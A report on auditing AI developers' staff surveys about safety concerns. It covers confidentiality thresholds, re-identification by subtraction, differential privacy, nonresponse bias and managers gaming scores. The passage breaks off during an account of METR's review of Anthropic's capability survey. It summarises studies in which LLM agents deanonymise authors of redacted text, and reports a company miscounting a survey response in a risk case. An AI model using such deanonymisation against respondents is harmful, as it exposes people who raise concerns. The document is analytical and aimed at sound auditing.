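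Employers that promise confidentiality may also have more access to survey answers than staff assume. On Viva Glint, Microsoft's survey platform, an employer can arrange to receive raw responses. According to Microsoft's *How Viva Glint protects your privacy*, staff then see a statement that a limited number of people at their organisation will have access to their identifiable answers. Quantum Workplace, another platform, has a "Mixed Confidential" setting for employers that need raw responses, although the company strongly recommends a stricter setting for engagement surveys.

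US federal agencies must now send the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) one row of data per respondent, including the person's work unit. One of the required questions is whether people can disclose a suspected violation without fear of reprisal. The file must not contain personal identifiers, but in a work unit of three people, a row may still be enough to identify the respondent. OPM requires agencies to tell staff that it will receive these records. An auditor should compare the exact wording of a developer's confidentiality promise with a list of everyone who can open the data.

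### How many people must answer?

Most organisations set a minimum reporting group size, the smallest number of respondents for which they show a group's results. The NHS Staff Survey's minimum is ten. The NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre's *Technical Guide to the 2025 Staff Survey Data* (2025) says this minimum is meant to protect confidentiality and make the results robust.

OPM's Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS) also reported work units in groups of at least ten, according to *How the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS) Stays Confidential* (2019), a guide for staff at the National Institutes of Health. For categories of staff, such as supervisors or senior leaders, the minimum was four, according to OPM's *Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey Results* (2024). Both minimums were meant to protect confidentiality. In *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements*, Kupor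 (2026) told agencies in July to run their own surveys instead, and Wagner (2026), in *OPM formally ends FEVS in favor of agency-specific surveys*, reported the formal end of FEVS on November 3. OPM's guidance for the new surveys keeps the minimum of ten and advises a higher one where a combination of characteristics could identify someone. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, sets a minimum of 30 for demographic groups in its independent survey of federal staff, according to *Answering your questions about our new Public Service Viewpoint Survey*.

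Commercial platforms tend to set lower minimums. Microsoft's *Understand Viva Glint confidentiality and suppression in reports* and 15Five's *Set a confidentiality threshold for engagement campaigns* both give a default of five, which employers can reduce to three. Quantum Workplace recommends five, to protect confidentiality and keep respondents' trust. Simployer's *Anonymity threshold* also recommends five, but suggests that a company with many small teams might use three. Gallup's *Are there times when I won’t receive a report* gives a default of four, which employers can raise, to protect confidentiality.

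On Microsoft's forum, staff member benho (2023) explains the choice of five in *What is a key rationale for setting 5 as the lower bound*, arguing that someone who knows one answer should not be able to deduce the others. If two people average 3 and one of them answered 5, the other must have answered 1. By itself, this argument supports a minimum of three rather than five, and even three is sometimes too few. If three people average 2.33, their answers add up to 7, so a manager who knows that one of them answered 5 can deduce that the other two both answered 1.

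The other main reason for a minimum group size is that small groups give unstable scores (benho, 2023, *Why does Viva Glint generally recommend a minimum size of 5*). If one person switches from 5 to 1, the mean falls by 0.8 in a team of five but by 0.4 in a team of ten. This instability is a good reason not to rank small teams, but a poor reason to withhold a possible warning from an auditor. If a developer has hidden a team's results, the auditor should ask which of the two reasons applied.

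### Finding one person by subtraction

Suppose a department has 12 respondents, and its report also shows results for the 11 who work at headquarters. Both groups are above a minimum of ten. On the statement "It is safe to report a safety problem here", the department averages 4.00 and the headquarters group 4.27. If answers are whole numbers, the scores total 48 and 47, so the one respondent who works elsewhere answered 1.

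- The department's answers add up to 12 × 4.00 = 48.
- The headquarters answers add up to 11 × 4.27, or 47 to the nearest whole number.
- The twelfth person, who works in another office, must have answered 48 − 47 = 1.

Rounding the averages to one decimal place would not have helped, because twelve whole-number answers with a rounded average of 4.0 must add up to 48, and eleven with a rounded average of 4.3 must add up to 47.

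A manager can produce the two figures in a few clicks on a dashboard with filters, even if nobody publishes them side by side. Info-Tech Research Group says this was once possible on Culture Amp, a survey platform that hides groups of fewer than five. An administrator could view a small team together with a large one, then filter the results to show only the large team. Culture Amp later stopped showing the combined group if it contained a group that was too small.

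A similar comparison works between surveys. If a team of 11 hires one person and the original members answer as they did last time, the change in the total is the newcomer's answer. The manager can't be sure that nobody else changed their answer, but may act on the guess anyway.

The usual defence is complementary suppression, which means hiding a second group's result so that nobody can work out the first by subtraction. Suppose a department of 30 has teams of 12, 10 and 8, and the report shows that 15 people in the department fear retaliation, including six in the team of 12 and seven in the team of 10. The result for the team of 8 is hidden, but anyone can calculate that it is 15 − 6 − 7 = 2. If the software also hides the result for the team of 10, readers learn only that nine of the 18 people in the two hidden teams fear retaliation. The drawback is that the report loses the result for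 a team large enough to be shown.

FEVS followed a version of this rule. If only one category of staff had fewer than four responses, OPM hid the results for every category in that question. If several categories did, OPM hid only those, because subtracting the visible results from the overall total would reveal only the hidden categories' combined total.

The default settings on commercial platforms protect people less than staff might expect. Culture Amp's recommended setting hides the next smallest group only when a group has a single respondent. According to Microsoft's *Understanding Viva Glint confidentiality*, Viva Glint hides further groups until those it has hidden reach a second threshold. The default for that threshold is two people. These settings can therefore still reveal how two people answered. If 12 people average 4.0 and ten of them average 4.6, the other two people's scores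 total 48 − 46 = 2, so both answered 1. Culture Amp also has a stronger setting that protects small groups with more than one respondent.

Viva Glint lifts this protection for parent teams with at least 400 respondents, according to Microsoft's *Manage Viva Glint confidentiality thresholds*. This is reasonable if the report rounds to whole percentages, since rounding can shift the total by up to two people, but risky if the report gives exact counts.

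### When everyone gives the same answer

Suppose all 12 members of a team answer "no" to the question "If you reported a failed safety test, would the company delay the release?" The report shows 0% "yes", so their manager knows how each of them answered. Of the minimum group sizes mentioned here, only 30 would have kept this result out of the report. Complementary suppression would not help, because the manager did not work out the answers by subtracting one result from another. If 11 had answered "no" and one "yes", the person who answered "yes" would know how everyone else had answered.

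Unanimous answers are quite likely when opinion is lopsided. If each employee has a 90% chance of answering "no", independently of the others, everyone in a team of ten will answer "no" about 35% of the time. If almost all of a developer's staff distrust it, results for teams of this size would therefore reveal many employees' answers.

OPM's public data file from FEVS had the same weakness. OPM looked for respondents who shared their work unit and background with too few others, and blanked out their characteristics one at a time until at least five people matched. An intruder could not tell which of the matching records belonged to a particular employee, but would still learn that employee's answer if all the records had the same one.

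Printing "under 20%" instead of 0% can reduce the problem. With 12 respondents, that could mean none, one or two people, so any member might have given that answer. Full distributions help an auditor find low scorers, but they make the problem worse because they show which answers nobody gave. Distributions should therefore have a higher minimum than averages. Simployer lets employers set separate minimums for distributions and averages.

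### Adding noise to the results

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person from a published result. The analyst adds random noise to each result before publishing it, whereas in randomized response each person's answer already contains the noise. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. Changing one person's answer can multiply the probability of any published result by at most e^ε, or about 2.7 when ε is 1.

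Suppose a manager knows how seven members of a team of eight answered, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the eighth said "yes". With epsilon at 1, no published figure can justify raising that estimate above 73%.

For the share of a group answering "yes", the noise usually comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. With n respondents:

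standard deviation of the noise = √2 / (n × ε)

One person in a team of eight can change the share answering "yes" by 12.5 percentage points, so the noise must be large enough to hide that change. With epsilon at 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.41/8, or about 18 points. If two of the eight answered "yes" (25%), the published figure would fall between −12% and 62% in 95% of cases. It would be nearly useless for distinguishing a team where nobody is afraid from one where half are.

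Asking more questions makes this worse, because what people can learn from each result adds up. If four questions share a total epsilon of 1, each gets only 0.25 and needs four times as much noise:

| Respondents | One question (ε = 1) | Four questions (total ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 points | 71 points |
| 50 | 3 points | 11 points |
| 400 | 0.4 points | 1.4 points |

Raising epsilon to 5 would cut the noise for one question in the team of eight to 3.5 points. But the manager's estimate could then rise from 50% to 99%, so the eighth member would have almost no protection. Differential privacy suits a company-wide result, where the noise barely affects accuracy, but it cannot make a small team's result both safe and useful.

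### What comments reveal

These methods protect numbers. Differential privacy and similar frameworks assume a structured database, as Lermen and colleagues point out, but survey comments are ordinary sentences. Viva Glint shows comments word for word once ten people have responded to a question, and Simployer applies no minimum to comments by default.

A written comment may identify its writer no matter how many other people commented. Suppose someone writes, "They reran the biology test after Tuesday's result came out too high." If only three people knew about Tuesday's result, their director can narrow the writer down to those three, and may recognise which one it was by a favourite word or punctuation habit.

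Language models can now do this kind of matching cheaply. Lermen and colleagues took 33 partly redacted interviews in which scientists discussed their work with an AI interviewer, and gave profiles based on them to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named nine scientists, got two wrong and gave no name for the other 22. The researchers had to judge the matches by hand, so these counts are uncertain. Li had earlier named six of 24 scientists from the same collection of interviews.

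A larger experiment used 338 people who had linked their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to their LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, the agent identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. The process cost $1 to $4 per person. People who publicly link their accounts aren't trying to hide, so they are probably easier to find than a frightened employee.

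Matching is easier when there are fewer candidates. With at least 90% of its guesses correct, one version of the system identified 68% of people from 1,000 candidates and 55% from 89,000. A manager at an AI developer would have a few hundred candidates, or perhaps a dozen. More text also makes matching easier. In a test on film discussions, the system matched two sets of posts by the same person only 3% of the time when the sets had one film in common, but 48% of the time when they had ten or more. A single survey comment contains much less information than years of posts, although an employer could compare it with the employee's emails, documents and chat messages.

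Lermen and colleagues' system relied mainly on what people wrote about. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that also measures writing style. In a 2025 study by Du and colleagues, AI agents inferred sensitive personal attributes from pseudonymous posts with 85–92% accuracy. But Nyffenegger and colleagues found that even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions. None of these experiments used staff survey comments, so nobody knows how often these methods would work on them.

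The style-measuring agent can also guide authors towards wording that is harder to trace. But changing the style of a comment doesn't hide that its author knew about Tuesday's test. The rewrite would have to remove that detail, which is the part an auditor would want to investigate. A developer can at least store comments separately from ratings and team names, so that someone who recognises a comment doesn't also learn how its author answered the other questions. It should also warn people before they write, as Viva Glint does, and direct anyone with a specific incident to a reporting channel or an interview.

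### Teams too small to report

Teams that test models for dangerous capabilities or guard them against theft may have fewer than ten members. A minimum of ten respondents would leave these teams out of the results, although their members may be the first to see that a model is unsafe. Larger teams can also be left out if too few members respond. At a 60% response rate, a team needs 17 members to reach ten respondents.

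An auditor with access to the unsuppressed results can avoid part of this problem, but the board and other readers of the report would still see a blank. Lowering the minimum to five would fill some of the blanks, but it would also make subtraction and unanimous answers more revealing. There are three other options.

A developer could pool answers from several surveys to reach the minimum number of responses. If six of a team's eight members respond each quarter, two quarters produce 12 responses, which is above the minimum. But those 12 responses may come from the same six people, so a unanimous result would still expose all of them. To count people instead of responses, the company would have to link the surveys, and they would no longer be anonymous. Pooling also delays reporting, so a team that became frightened in January might not appear in a report until summer. Pooling works best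 in teams whose members change often.

**Combining similar teams.** Suppose eight people test dangerous capabilities, seven others handle security, and all 15 respond. If four of the testers fear retaliation and nobody in security does, the report shows four out of 15, or 27%, for the two teams combined. The auditor can't tell which team the four belong to, but has only two teams to look into. Merging the testers with a large product team instead would dilute the warning, as in the example of Team B. The company should therefore decide which teams to combine before the survey opens, based on the kind of danger their staff are likely to see, and should not report the combined teams separately in another table.

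**Confidential interviews.** An outside interviewer could speak to all eight testers instead of surveying them. The interviews would take only a couple of days, and the interviewer could ask what happened when someone last objected to a release. Interviewing everyone also protects the testers, because a manager learns nothing from seeing who went in. But the interviewer knows who said what, so the testers have to trust a promise of confidentiality and may be less frank than they would be on a form, as university alumni were when interviewed by phone.

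For most developers, the best choice is probably to combine similar teams in the survey and interview everyone in the smallest teams. The survey gives a figure the company can compare from year to year, and the interviews can explain it. The interviewer should also attribute findings to the combined group. If three testers describe the same cancelled test, "several people in testing and security" protects them better than "three of the eight testers", but the auditor should ask all three before including a detail that only they could have known.

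## What do falling response rates do to the evidence?

Interviewing everyone is practical in a team of eight. In a company of hundreds, an auditor has to rely on a survey that some people will ignore. The response rate is the share of invited people who respond. Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when those who do not answer differ from those who do. For a mean or a percentage, the bias is:

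bias = share not responding × (respondents' result − nonrespondents' result)

Suppose a developer invites 400 employees and 240 (60%) respond. Of those, 204 (85%) feel safe raising concerns. If 55% of the 160 who did not respond feel safe, the bias is 0.40 × (85 − 55), or 12 percentage points, and the true figure is 73%. If 85% of the nonrespondents feel safe, there is no bias.

The auditor knows how many people didn't respond but not what they think. If none of the 160 nonrespondents feel safe, the true share of staff who feel safe is 204/400, or 51%. If all of them do, it is 364/400, or 91%. The gap between these bounds always equals the share who did not respond, here 40 percentage points. So even if every respondent answered truthfully, the survey alone shows only that at least 51% of staff feel safe.

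### What could narrow the range?

Most survey reports rely on the unstated assumption that nonrespondents resemble respondents, which gives 85%. A weaker assumption is that they resemble respondents from their own team or rank. The analyst can then weight the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its size. Suppose 100 of the 400 employees test models. Only 30 of them respond, and 18 of those (60%) feel safe. Among the other 300 employees, 210 respond and 186 (89%) feel safe. Weighting the testers as a quarter of the company lowers the overall figure from 85% to 81%.

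Fear undermines both assumptions. If frightened testers avoid the survey for the same reason they avoid the hotline, the 70 who didn't answer are more frightened than the 30 who did, and weighting by team won't correct for that. An auditor could assume only that nonrespondents are no more likely to feel safe than respondents, which gives a range of 51% to 85%. The true figure could be higher, because contented people may also ignore surveys, but in an audit it is safer to underestimate how many people feel safe than to overestimate it.

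### Forgetting and refusing

Research on why people don't respond could narrow the range further. In one method, population profiling, researchers record people's attitudes in a setting where nearly everyone completes a questionnaire, such as a training class, and later send them a seemingly unrelated survey to see who answers. Rogelberg, Conway and colleagues (2003) used this method with 405 people in *Profiling active and passive nonrespondents to an organizational survey*. About 15% were "active" nonrespondents, who chose not to respond and were less satisfied with the organisation running the survey. Most nonrespondents were "passive", meaning they failed to respond for reasons such as forgetting, and had similar attitudes to respondents. The researchers concluded that nonresponse bias was not a substantial concern for questions about satisfaction.

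If 60 of the developer's 400 employees (15%) refused on purpose, the other 100 nonrespondents forgot. If those 100 resemble respondents, 85 of them feel safe. The true share of employees who feel safe is then between 72% and 87%, depending on how many of the 60 who refused feel safe.

That range is much more useful, but the 15% may not apply to an AI developer. *Organizational survey response* (Spitzmüller and Glenn, 2006), a review of this research, points out that the main profiling studies surveyed students about their university. Students don't risk a salary or unvested shares by answering frankly. A question about satisfaction is also much less sensitive than one about retaliation.

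Evidence on whether employees who skip surveys differ from those who answer them is mixed. In *Employee attitude surveys*, Rogelberg, Luong and colleagues (2000) compared employees who would refuse a survey request with those who would comply, using a sample of 194 people from a wide variety of organisations. Those who would refuse were less satisfied with their supervisors and more inclined to quit, but no less satisfied with their pay. These were only intentions, and in the profiling studies most people who said they would complete a later survey never did. In *Employee Surveys Administered Online*, Thompson and Surface (2007) found that military and civilian workers who completed a climate survey were broadly similar to those who did not.

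### Does a higher response rate help?

A company can raise its response rate without reducing the bias. Suppose the developer sends reminders until all 100 forgetful employees have answered, while the 60 who refuse still don't, and none of those 60 feel safe. The response rate rises from 60% to 85%, but the survey result stays at 85% and the true share at 72%. The share not responding has fallen, but the remaining nonrespondents now differ more from everyone else:

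| | Before reminders | After reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Share not responding | 40% | 15% |
| Respondents who feel safe | 85% | 85% |
| Nonrespondents who feel safe | 53% | 0% |
| Bias | 13 points | 13 points |

Real surveys show a similarly weak connection. Groves and Peytcheva compiled the results of 59 specialised studies in 2008 and found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and bias, according to the US National Academies. The formula helps explain this, because the difference between respondents and nonrespondents varies by question even when the nonresponse rate may be the same throughout a survey. People who skip a survey out of fear may have ordinary views on pay and very unusual ones on retaliation.

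A high overall response rate can also hide a low rate in one group. Holtom, Baruch and colleagues (2022), in *Survey response rates*, give an example in which 90% of the majority respond but only 10% of a minority that makes up a fifth of the population. The overall rate is 74%, which most readers would consider good. At a developer with 400 staff, the minority might be 80 people who work on safety, of whom eight respond. If 90% of the majority and 30% of the minority feel safe raising concerns, the survey result is 88%, although the true share across all staff is 78%.

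### Are response rates falling?

Response rates have fallen in several large government surveys. The NHS Staff Survey's rate fell from 51% in 2024 to 49% in 2025, according to the NHS (2026). The number of responses, 766,285, was still well above the 2021 figure of 648,594, so it is a poor guide to the response rate. In the UK government's *Civil Service People Survey 2025*, the rate fell from 61% to 59%.

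The response rate for FEVS, the US federal employee survey, has declined over a longer period. Ogrysko (2016) reported that it fell from 49.7% in 2015 to 45.8% in 2016. It was 39% in 2023 and rose to 41% in 2024, according to OPM (2024).

But some response rates have risen. NHS England, the body that oversees the health service, had a record 66% response from its own staff in 2025 (NHS England, 2026). Holtom and colleagues examined 1,014 surveys reported in 17 management and psychology journals and found that the average response rate rose from 53% in 2010 to 68% in 2020. An earlier review of the same journals had found an average of 48% in 2005.

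These published response rates are probably higher than those of surveys in general, because editors and reviewers often object to low rates and studies with poor ones may never appear. The number of articles that gave no response rate also rose, from 25 in 2010 to 74 in 2020. A developer with a 60% response rate should therefore not conclude from the 68% average that its staff are unusually reluctant to respond.

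### How the US federal survey ended

OPM cancelled the 2025 FEVS. FedManager's *OPM Cancels Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey for 2025, Retooling for 2026* (2025) reported that OPM told agencies it wanted to align the survey with the administration's objectives. OPM later also cited costs. Since July 2026, agencies have been responsible for their own surveys and can choose the timing, method and eligibility rules. In *OPM Dismantles Centralized Federal Employee Survey, Abandoning Workplace Accountability and Transparency* (2026), the Partnership for Public Service argued that the public and Congress would probably lose a full picture of how well the government is managed.

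The Partnership for Public Service had tried to fill the gap with its own survey in late 2025. It reported that only 22.5% of respondents were confident they could report a suspected violation without retribution. The blog post *Federal workforce unhappy, disengaged, new survey finds* (2026) gives the corresponding figure from the 2024 FEVS as 71.9%. FedManager's *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data* reported that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, dismissed the new survey because it drew roughly 11,000 responses from a workforce of two million, or about 0.5%.

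The main problem is that respondents selected themselves, not that they were a small share of the workforce. A random sample of 11,000 would be accurate to within about one percentage point. But the Partnership and its partner organisations invited federal employees to take an open survey, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to do so. If 71.9% of the workforce still felt safe, about 560,000 people would not, and responses from fewer than 9,000 of them would have been enough to produce the new result. The Partnership weighted the responses, but weighting can't remove this kind of selection. Its *2025 Public Service Viewpoint Survey Methodology* also warns against comparing the results directly with earlier federal surveys.

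None of this shows that confidence held up. The official 2024 figure of 71.9% was also uncertain. With a 41% response rate, and ignoring weights, the true share could have been anywhere from 29% to 88%. An employer that cancels its own survey leaves outsiders with weaker evidence, which it can then criticise as weak.

### Survey fatigue

People often blame low response on "survey fatigue", which can mean that staff receive too many surveys, that the surveys are too long, or that nothing happened after the last one. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

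The most direct evidence concerns employers' failure to act on survey results. In a study of 194 employees by Rogelberg, Luong and colleagues, those who would refuse a survey were more likely to believe that their organisation does not act on survey data. This doesn't prove that inaction causes refusal, because people who dislike their employer may both refuse its surveys and believe the worst about it. OPM also warns agencies that employees who see no response to one survey are less likely to complete the next, but it gives no data.

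There is less support for the other two explanations, length and frequency. The UK government shortened its civil service survey in 2025 and the response rate still fell, though it might have fallen further with the longer version. On frequency, Holtom and colleagues cite research in which surveys with three to five reminders had lower response rates than those with fewer. But organisations send more reminders when few people have responded, and the number of reminders doesn't measure how often people are surveyed.

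If staff stop responding mainly because they think the company ignores surveys, they probably also think it ignores safety reports. Their absence would then raise the score most on the question of whether the company would act on a concern. Before reading this year's results, an auditor should ask what the company changed in response to last year's.

### People who never receive the survey

The response rate covers only people the company invited. OPM's *Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey Results Technical Report* (2024) shows how many people an invitation list can leave out. Contractors were ineligible, and the list missed later recruits because OPM took it from staff records for November 2023, about six months before the survey opened. OPM then removed people who had since left and made other corrections, which cut the list from 1,741,334 names to 1,645,841.

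Leaving out contractors would matter at an AI developer that uses them to test models. Suppose the developer with 400 employees also has 100 contractors and doesn't invite them. Its response rate is still 60%, but the 240 respondents are only 48% of the people who might see a danger. Counting the contractors as nonrespondents widens the bounds from 51–91% to 41–93%.

OPM's current guidance lets each agency decide whether to invite employees on extended leave to take the survey. Most absences have nothing to do with safety, but someone who goes on sick leave after a dispute with a director may know more about retaliation than anyone in the office. Even if she counts as eligible, she won't see an invitation sent to a work email account she can't open.

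Departures can raise a score even if everyone responds. Suppose 60 of a developer's 400 employees are afraid to raise concerns, and 30 of them leave during the year. The company replaces them with recruits who have seen no retaliation and feel safe.

| | Afraid | Feel safe | Share who feel safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 60 | 340 | 85% |
| After 30 frightened staff leave | 30 | 340 | 92% |
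| After 30 recruits join | 30 | 370 | 92.5% |

The score has risen by 7.5 points although nobody has changed their mind. Leaving out the recruits wouldn't help, because the 370 people who stayed also score 92%. Comparing those 370 with their own earlier answers would show no improvement, since 340 of them felt safe in the first survey too. That comparison requires linking the two surveys, which rules out anonymity. The company could instead ask whether people feel safer than they did a year ago, but their memories may be unreliable.

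### Checks an auditor can run

Researchers have often neglected to check for nonresponse bias. *The Reporting of Nonresponse Analyses in Survey Research* (2007) found that fewer than a third of survey studies reported any analysis of it. Each available check has a serious weakness, so it makes sense to use several.

The easiest check is to use the staff list to compare response rates by team and rank. OPM advises agencies to compare respondents with the whole workforce if the overall rate is low or varies a lot between units. It notes that supervisors and managers are more likely to respond. This would tend to raise a company's score if its managers answer more favourably than other staff, as NHS managers do. But the check can't show whether team members who didn't respond differ from those who did.

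The auditor can also compare early and late responders. If 90% of those who answered in the first week feel safe, but only 70% of those who answered after the final reminder do, people who never answered may feel even less safe. Spitzmüller and Glenn report that such differences are generally small, and that critics doubt whether late responders resemble people who never respond. A large gap like this is therefore reason to suspect that the survey overstates how safe employees feel, but finding no gap does little to rule that out.

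A short follow-up of nonrespondents gives more direct evidence. Suppose an outside firm picks 40 of the 160 nonrespondents at random and asks them one question from the survey. Thirty reply, and 18 of them (60%) feel safe. Among respondents, 85% felt safe. Weighting each group by its share of staff gives 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 60, or 75%, with a margin of error of about 7 points if the 30 are typical. If none of the ten who didn't reply feel safe, the estimate drops to 69%. The firm should ask the survey question rather than why people didn't respond. According to Spitzmüller and Glenn, nonrespondents usually say they had no time or never received the questionnaire, and are unlikely to admit to less polite reasons.

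Some people respond to the survey but skip the questions that worry them. Many reports base each percentage only on the people who answered that question, so the result doesn't show how many skipped it. If 24 of 240 respondents skip the question about retaliation and 184 of the other 216 say they feel safe, the report shows 85%, but only 77% of respondents said so. The auditor should compare the number who skipped this question with the number who skipped harmless questions near it.

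Skipped background questions can also bias results. Borg, Braun and Baumgärtner (2008), in *Attitudes of demographic item non‐respondents in employee surveys*, analysed a survey at a German company and found that employees with low commitment, poor job satisfaction and negative views of leadership were more likely to leave out details about themselves. If they don't name their team, their answers count towards the company's result but not the team's, so team results look too good. A developer that asks respondents to select their team should report the answers of those who left it blank as a separate group.

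None of these checks covers former employees, so the company also needs a survey of people who have left. An outside firm should run it a few months after they leave, when they may depend less on a reference from their old manager, and include the same question about feeling safe. The auditor can then compare leavers' answers with those of current staff and see which teams the leavers came from. The survey should include people the company fired as well as those who resigned, as the dismissals at OpenAI show.

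### Is a low response rate a sign of distrust?

Some evidence supports treating a low response rate as a result in itself. Spitzmüller and Glenn report that when researchers emailed active nonrespondents to ask why they had not taken part, those who replied expressed anger at the organisation behind the survey. High response rates also sometimes accompany good scores. Federal News Network (2024) reported that the US Energy Department had the highest response rate of any large agency in the 2024 FEVS, at 78%, and scored 80% for engagement, compared with 73% across the government.

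But response rates don't always rise and fall with engagement or trust. In the UK civil service, engagement rose by one point in 2025 while the response rate fell by two. At BP's refineries, 72% of the workforce answered the Baker Panel's questionnaire, although the panel found that trust was lacking at several sites. Those workers may have distrusted their managers but trusted an outside panel that had sent people to explain how it would protect them. A high rate can also be a bad sign if managers pressed their teams to respond.

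People also fail to respond for many innocent reasons. *Nonresponse bias and Survey Outcome Representativeness* (Kang, 2012), a study of military personnel, separates people who refused from those who never received the request, were on leave, had too much work or had technical problems. A testing team could easily have a low response rate in the week before a release because of heavy workload or technical problems.

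To tell whether people skipped the safety survey out of distrust or because they were busy, auditors can compare its response rate with that of an uncontroversial survey from the same month. Suppose 40% of the testing team answer the safety survey but 80% answer the IT department's survey about laptops, while in other teams about 70% answer each. Workload, leave and broken links should affect both surveys about equally, so they don't explain the testers' lower response to the safety survey. The testers might fear being identified or think the safety survey is pointless, and an interviewer could ask them which.

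## Who should run the survey, and what should the auditor see?

The AI developer, a survey vendor, the auditor or an independent body covering the whole industry could run the survey. Whoever runs it controls the staff list and the individual answers, and usually decides what to ask, when to ask it and who sees the results. An auditor needs the staff list, and sometimes the individual answers, to compare response rates by team or follow up with nonrespondents.

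| Arrangement | Who chooses questions and timing | Who holds the answers | Who could bury a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company runs it and shows the auditor a summary | The company | The company | The company |
| A vendor paid by the company runs it | Usually the company | The vendor, sometimes also the company | The company |
| The auditor runs it | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor, or the company if it can veto publication |
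| An independent body runs it for the whole industry | The body | The body or its contractor | The body or whoever funds it |

A company that runs its own survey knows which teams handle which dangers, so it can write targeted questions with little effort. But it can also survey staff in a quiet month, leave out the question about retaliation, or run two surveys and show the auditor only the one with better results. The auditor should therefore ask for a list of every staff survey from the period, including any the company abandoned.

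Hiring a vendor to run the survey protects respondents more than it helps the auditor. The vendor can keep managers from seeing individual answers, but the company, as the client, decides whether outsiders see the report. Before the survey opens, the company and vendor could agree that the vendor will send the full results to the company and the auditor on the same day.

If the auditor runs the survey, the company can't choose the questions. But the auditor still depends on the company for an accurate staff list. The auditor also has to judge evidence from its own survey, and has little incentive to point out that a question it wrote was confusing.

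An industry body could survey every developer's staff in the same weeks and publish the results together, so no company could hide its own. But a single decision could then remove everyone's results, as happened when the US Office of Personnel Management cancelled the 2025 survey of federal employees.

### How the NHS divides the work

The NHS Staff Survey is a good example of central coordination. According to the Coordination Centre's *NHS Staff Survey FAQs*, NHS England owns the survey, Picker Institute Europe runs the coordination centre under contract, and an independent advisory group supports both.

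According to the NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre's *Survey Documents* page, each trust must use the core questionnaire and the centre's covering emails and letters, but can add local questions. A trust therefore can't drop the question about feeling safe to speak up, or replace the standard invitation with a letter from the chief executive stressing the importance of a good score. It also can't delay the survey until a more favourable month, because the NHS used the same methods and timing in 2025 as in previous years.

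In the NHS Staff Survey, a contractor keeps employees' individual answers from their employer. The NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre's *Guidance for Organisations 2026* (2026) tells each employer to name two people to deal with the contractor and the centre. WUTH, a hospital trust in north-west England, assured employees in *Thank You to the 36% of Staff* (2025) that it could see how many had responded, but not who they were or what they had answered.

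NHS Employers' *Tell us what you want what you really really want* notes that trusts can analyse their results internally under embargo before the public sees them. This gives a trust time to prepare an explanation, but the results are still published centrally. NHS England also provides a template in which trusts report their response rate and show their scores beside a comparison group's for three consecutive years, which makes it harder to present a poor score as normal.

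A trust could still leave people off its staff list, and NHS England, which is responsible for much of the service's performance, could drop an embarrassing question from the whole survey. However, the anonymised data are an official statistic that anyone can look up, so outsiders would probably notice a missing question.

AI developers have no equivalent, since AIWI's survey does not compare companies. There are so few developers that an industry survey would be cheap by NHS standards, but someone would have to make them all take part.

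### When the score becomes a target

Suppose a developer pays managers a bonus if at least 80% of their team say they feel safe raising concerns. In a team of 20, 15 people (75%) say so, and the manager needs one more. She could spend months learning to take bad news better, or she could mention over lunch that next year's budget may depend on the survey, which might be enough to change one person's answer.

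An audit can create the same incentive for the whole company. If a score below 80% leads to a critical finding, senior managers have a reason to raise the score whether or not they want to hear about problems. They can do this by coaching staff, choosing a favourable week, changing who receives the survey or rewording a question, which makes the score less informative as more people start to rely on it.

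One of the clearest cases of coaching involved a student survey. In 2008, the BBC obtained a recording of staff in Kingston University's psychology department urging students to inflate their answers to Britain's National Student Survey. The staff argued that a poor result would make the students' degrees less valuable to employers. England's university funding council removed the department from that year's results. The students, like the staff, had a stake in the score. AI employees who own shares in their company would have a similar stake if a bad audit could lower the company's value.

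For 2017 to 2019, NHS England made a small part of trusts' income conditional on a five-point improvement in staff answers to two of three survey questions about health and wellbeing. This gave every trust a financial reason to want better answers, though it does not show that any trust manipulated them.

Well-documented cases of managers coaching staff on their survey answers, or timing a survey to get better results, are hard to find. This is only mildly reassuring, because informal coaching leaves no record and companies rarely have to explain their choice of survey dates. US federal agencies can now set their own dates, so an agency could wait until just after a pay rise.

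It is legitimate for managers to encourage people to respond to a survey, but doing so also gives them a chance to hint at what to write. Mersey Care, an NHS trust, gives its managers a guide to the survey and a flyer about incentives for taking part, though there is no sign that the trust coaches answers.

A developer can reduce the pressure on managers to influence survey answers by keeping team scores out of pay and promotion decisions. It could reward managers for completing agreed improvements instead. The auditor could choose the survey week from a three-month window without telling managers in advance, and add the question "Did anyone suggest how you should answer this survey?" If five of a team's 12 respondents say "yes", the auditor should treat that team's good score as a warning.

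### METR's review of a survey at Anthropic

An outside reviewer has already examined an AI developer's staff survey about what a model could do. The survey wasn't about speaking up, but the case shows how much can happen between staff answering a question and a company publishing the result.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Automated tests could no longer settle the question. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal test set, and in another it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 limit for ruling out that it matched an entry-level researcher.

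The argument therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether improvements to the software and tools around the model could, within three months, enable it to replace an entry-level researcher. The threshold was a probability above 50%, and according to the report, none of them believed the model met it.

METR began its formal review on March 6. It received the survey questions, details of Anthropic's follow-up with participants and other non-public material, and could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that five of the 16 participants had not initially chosen "unlikely", the answer for a probability below 50%. Anthropic had disclosed this in the system card it published with the model. It had messaged those five directly, and reported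 that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

METR then learned from Anthropic, in correspondence, that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic's explanation was that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had miscounted a missing response as a negative one. The number of people who put the probability below 50% therefore depends on which account a reader sees:

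- In the initial answers, it was 11 of 16 (69%).
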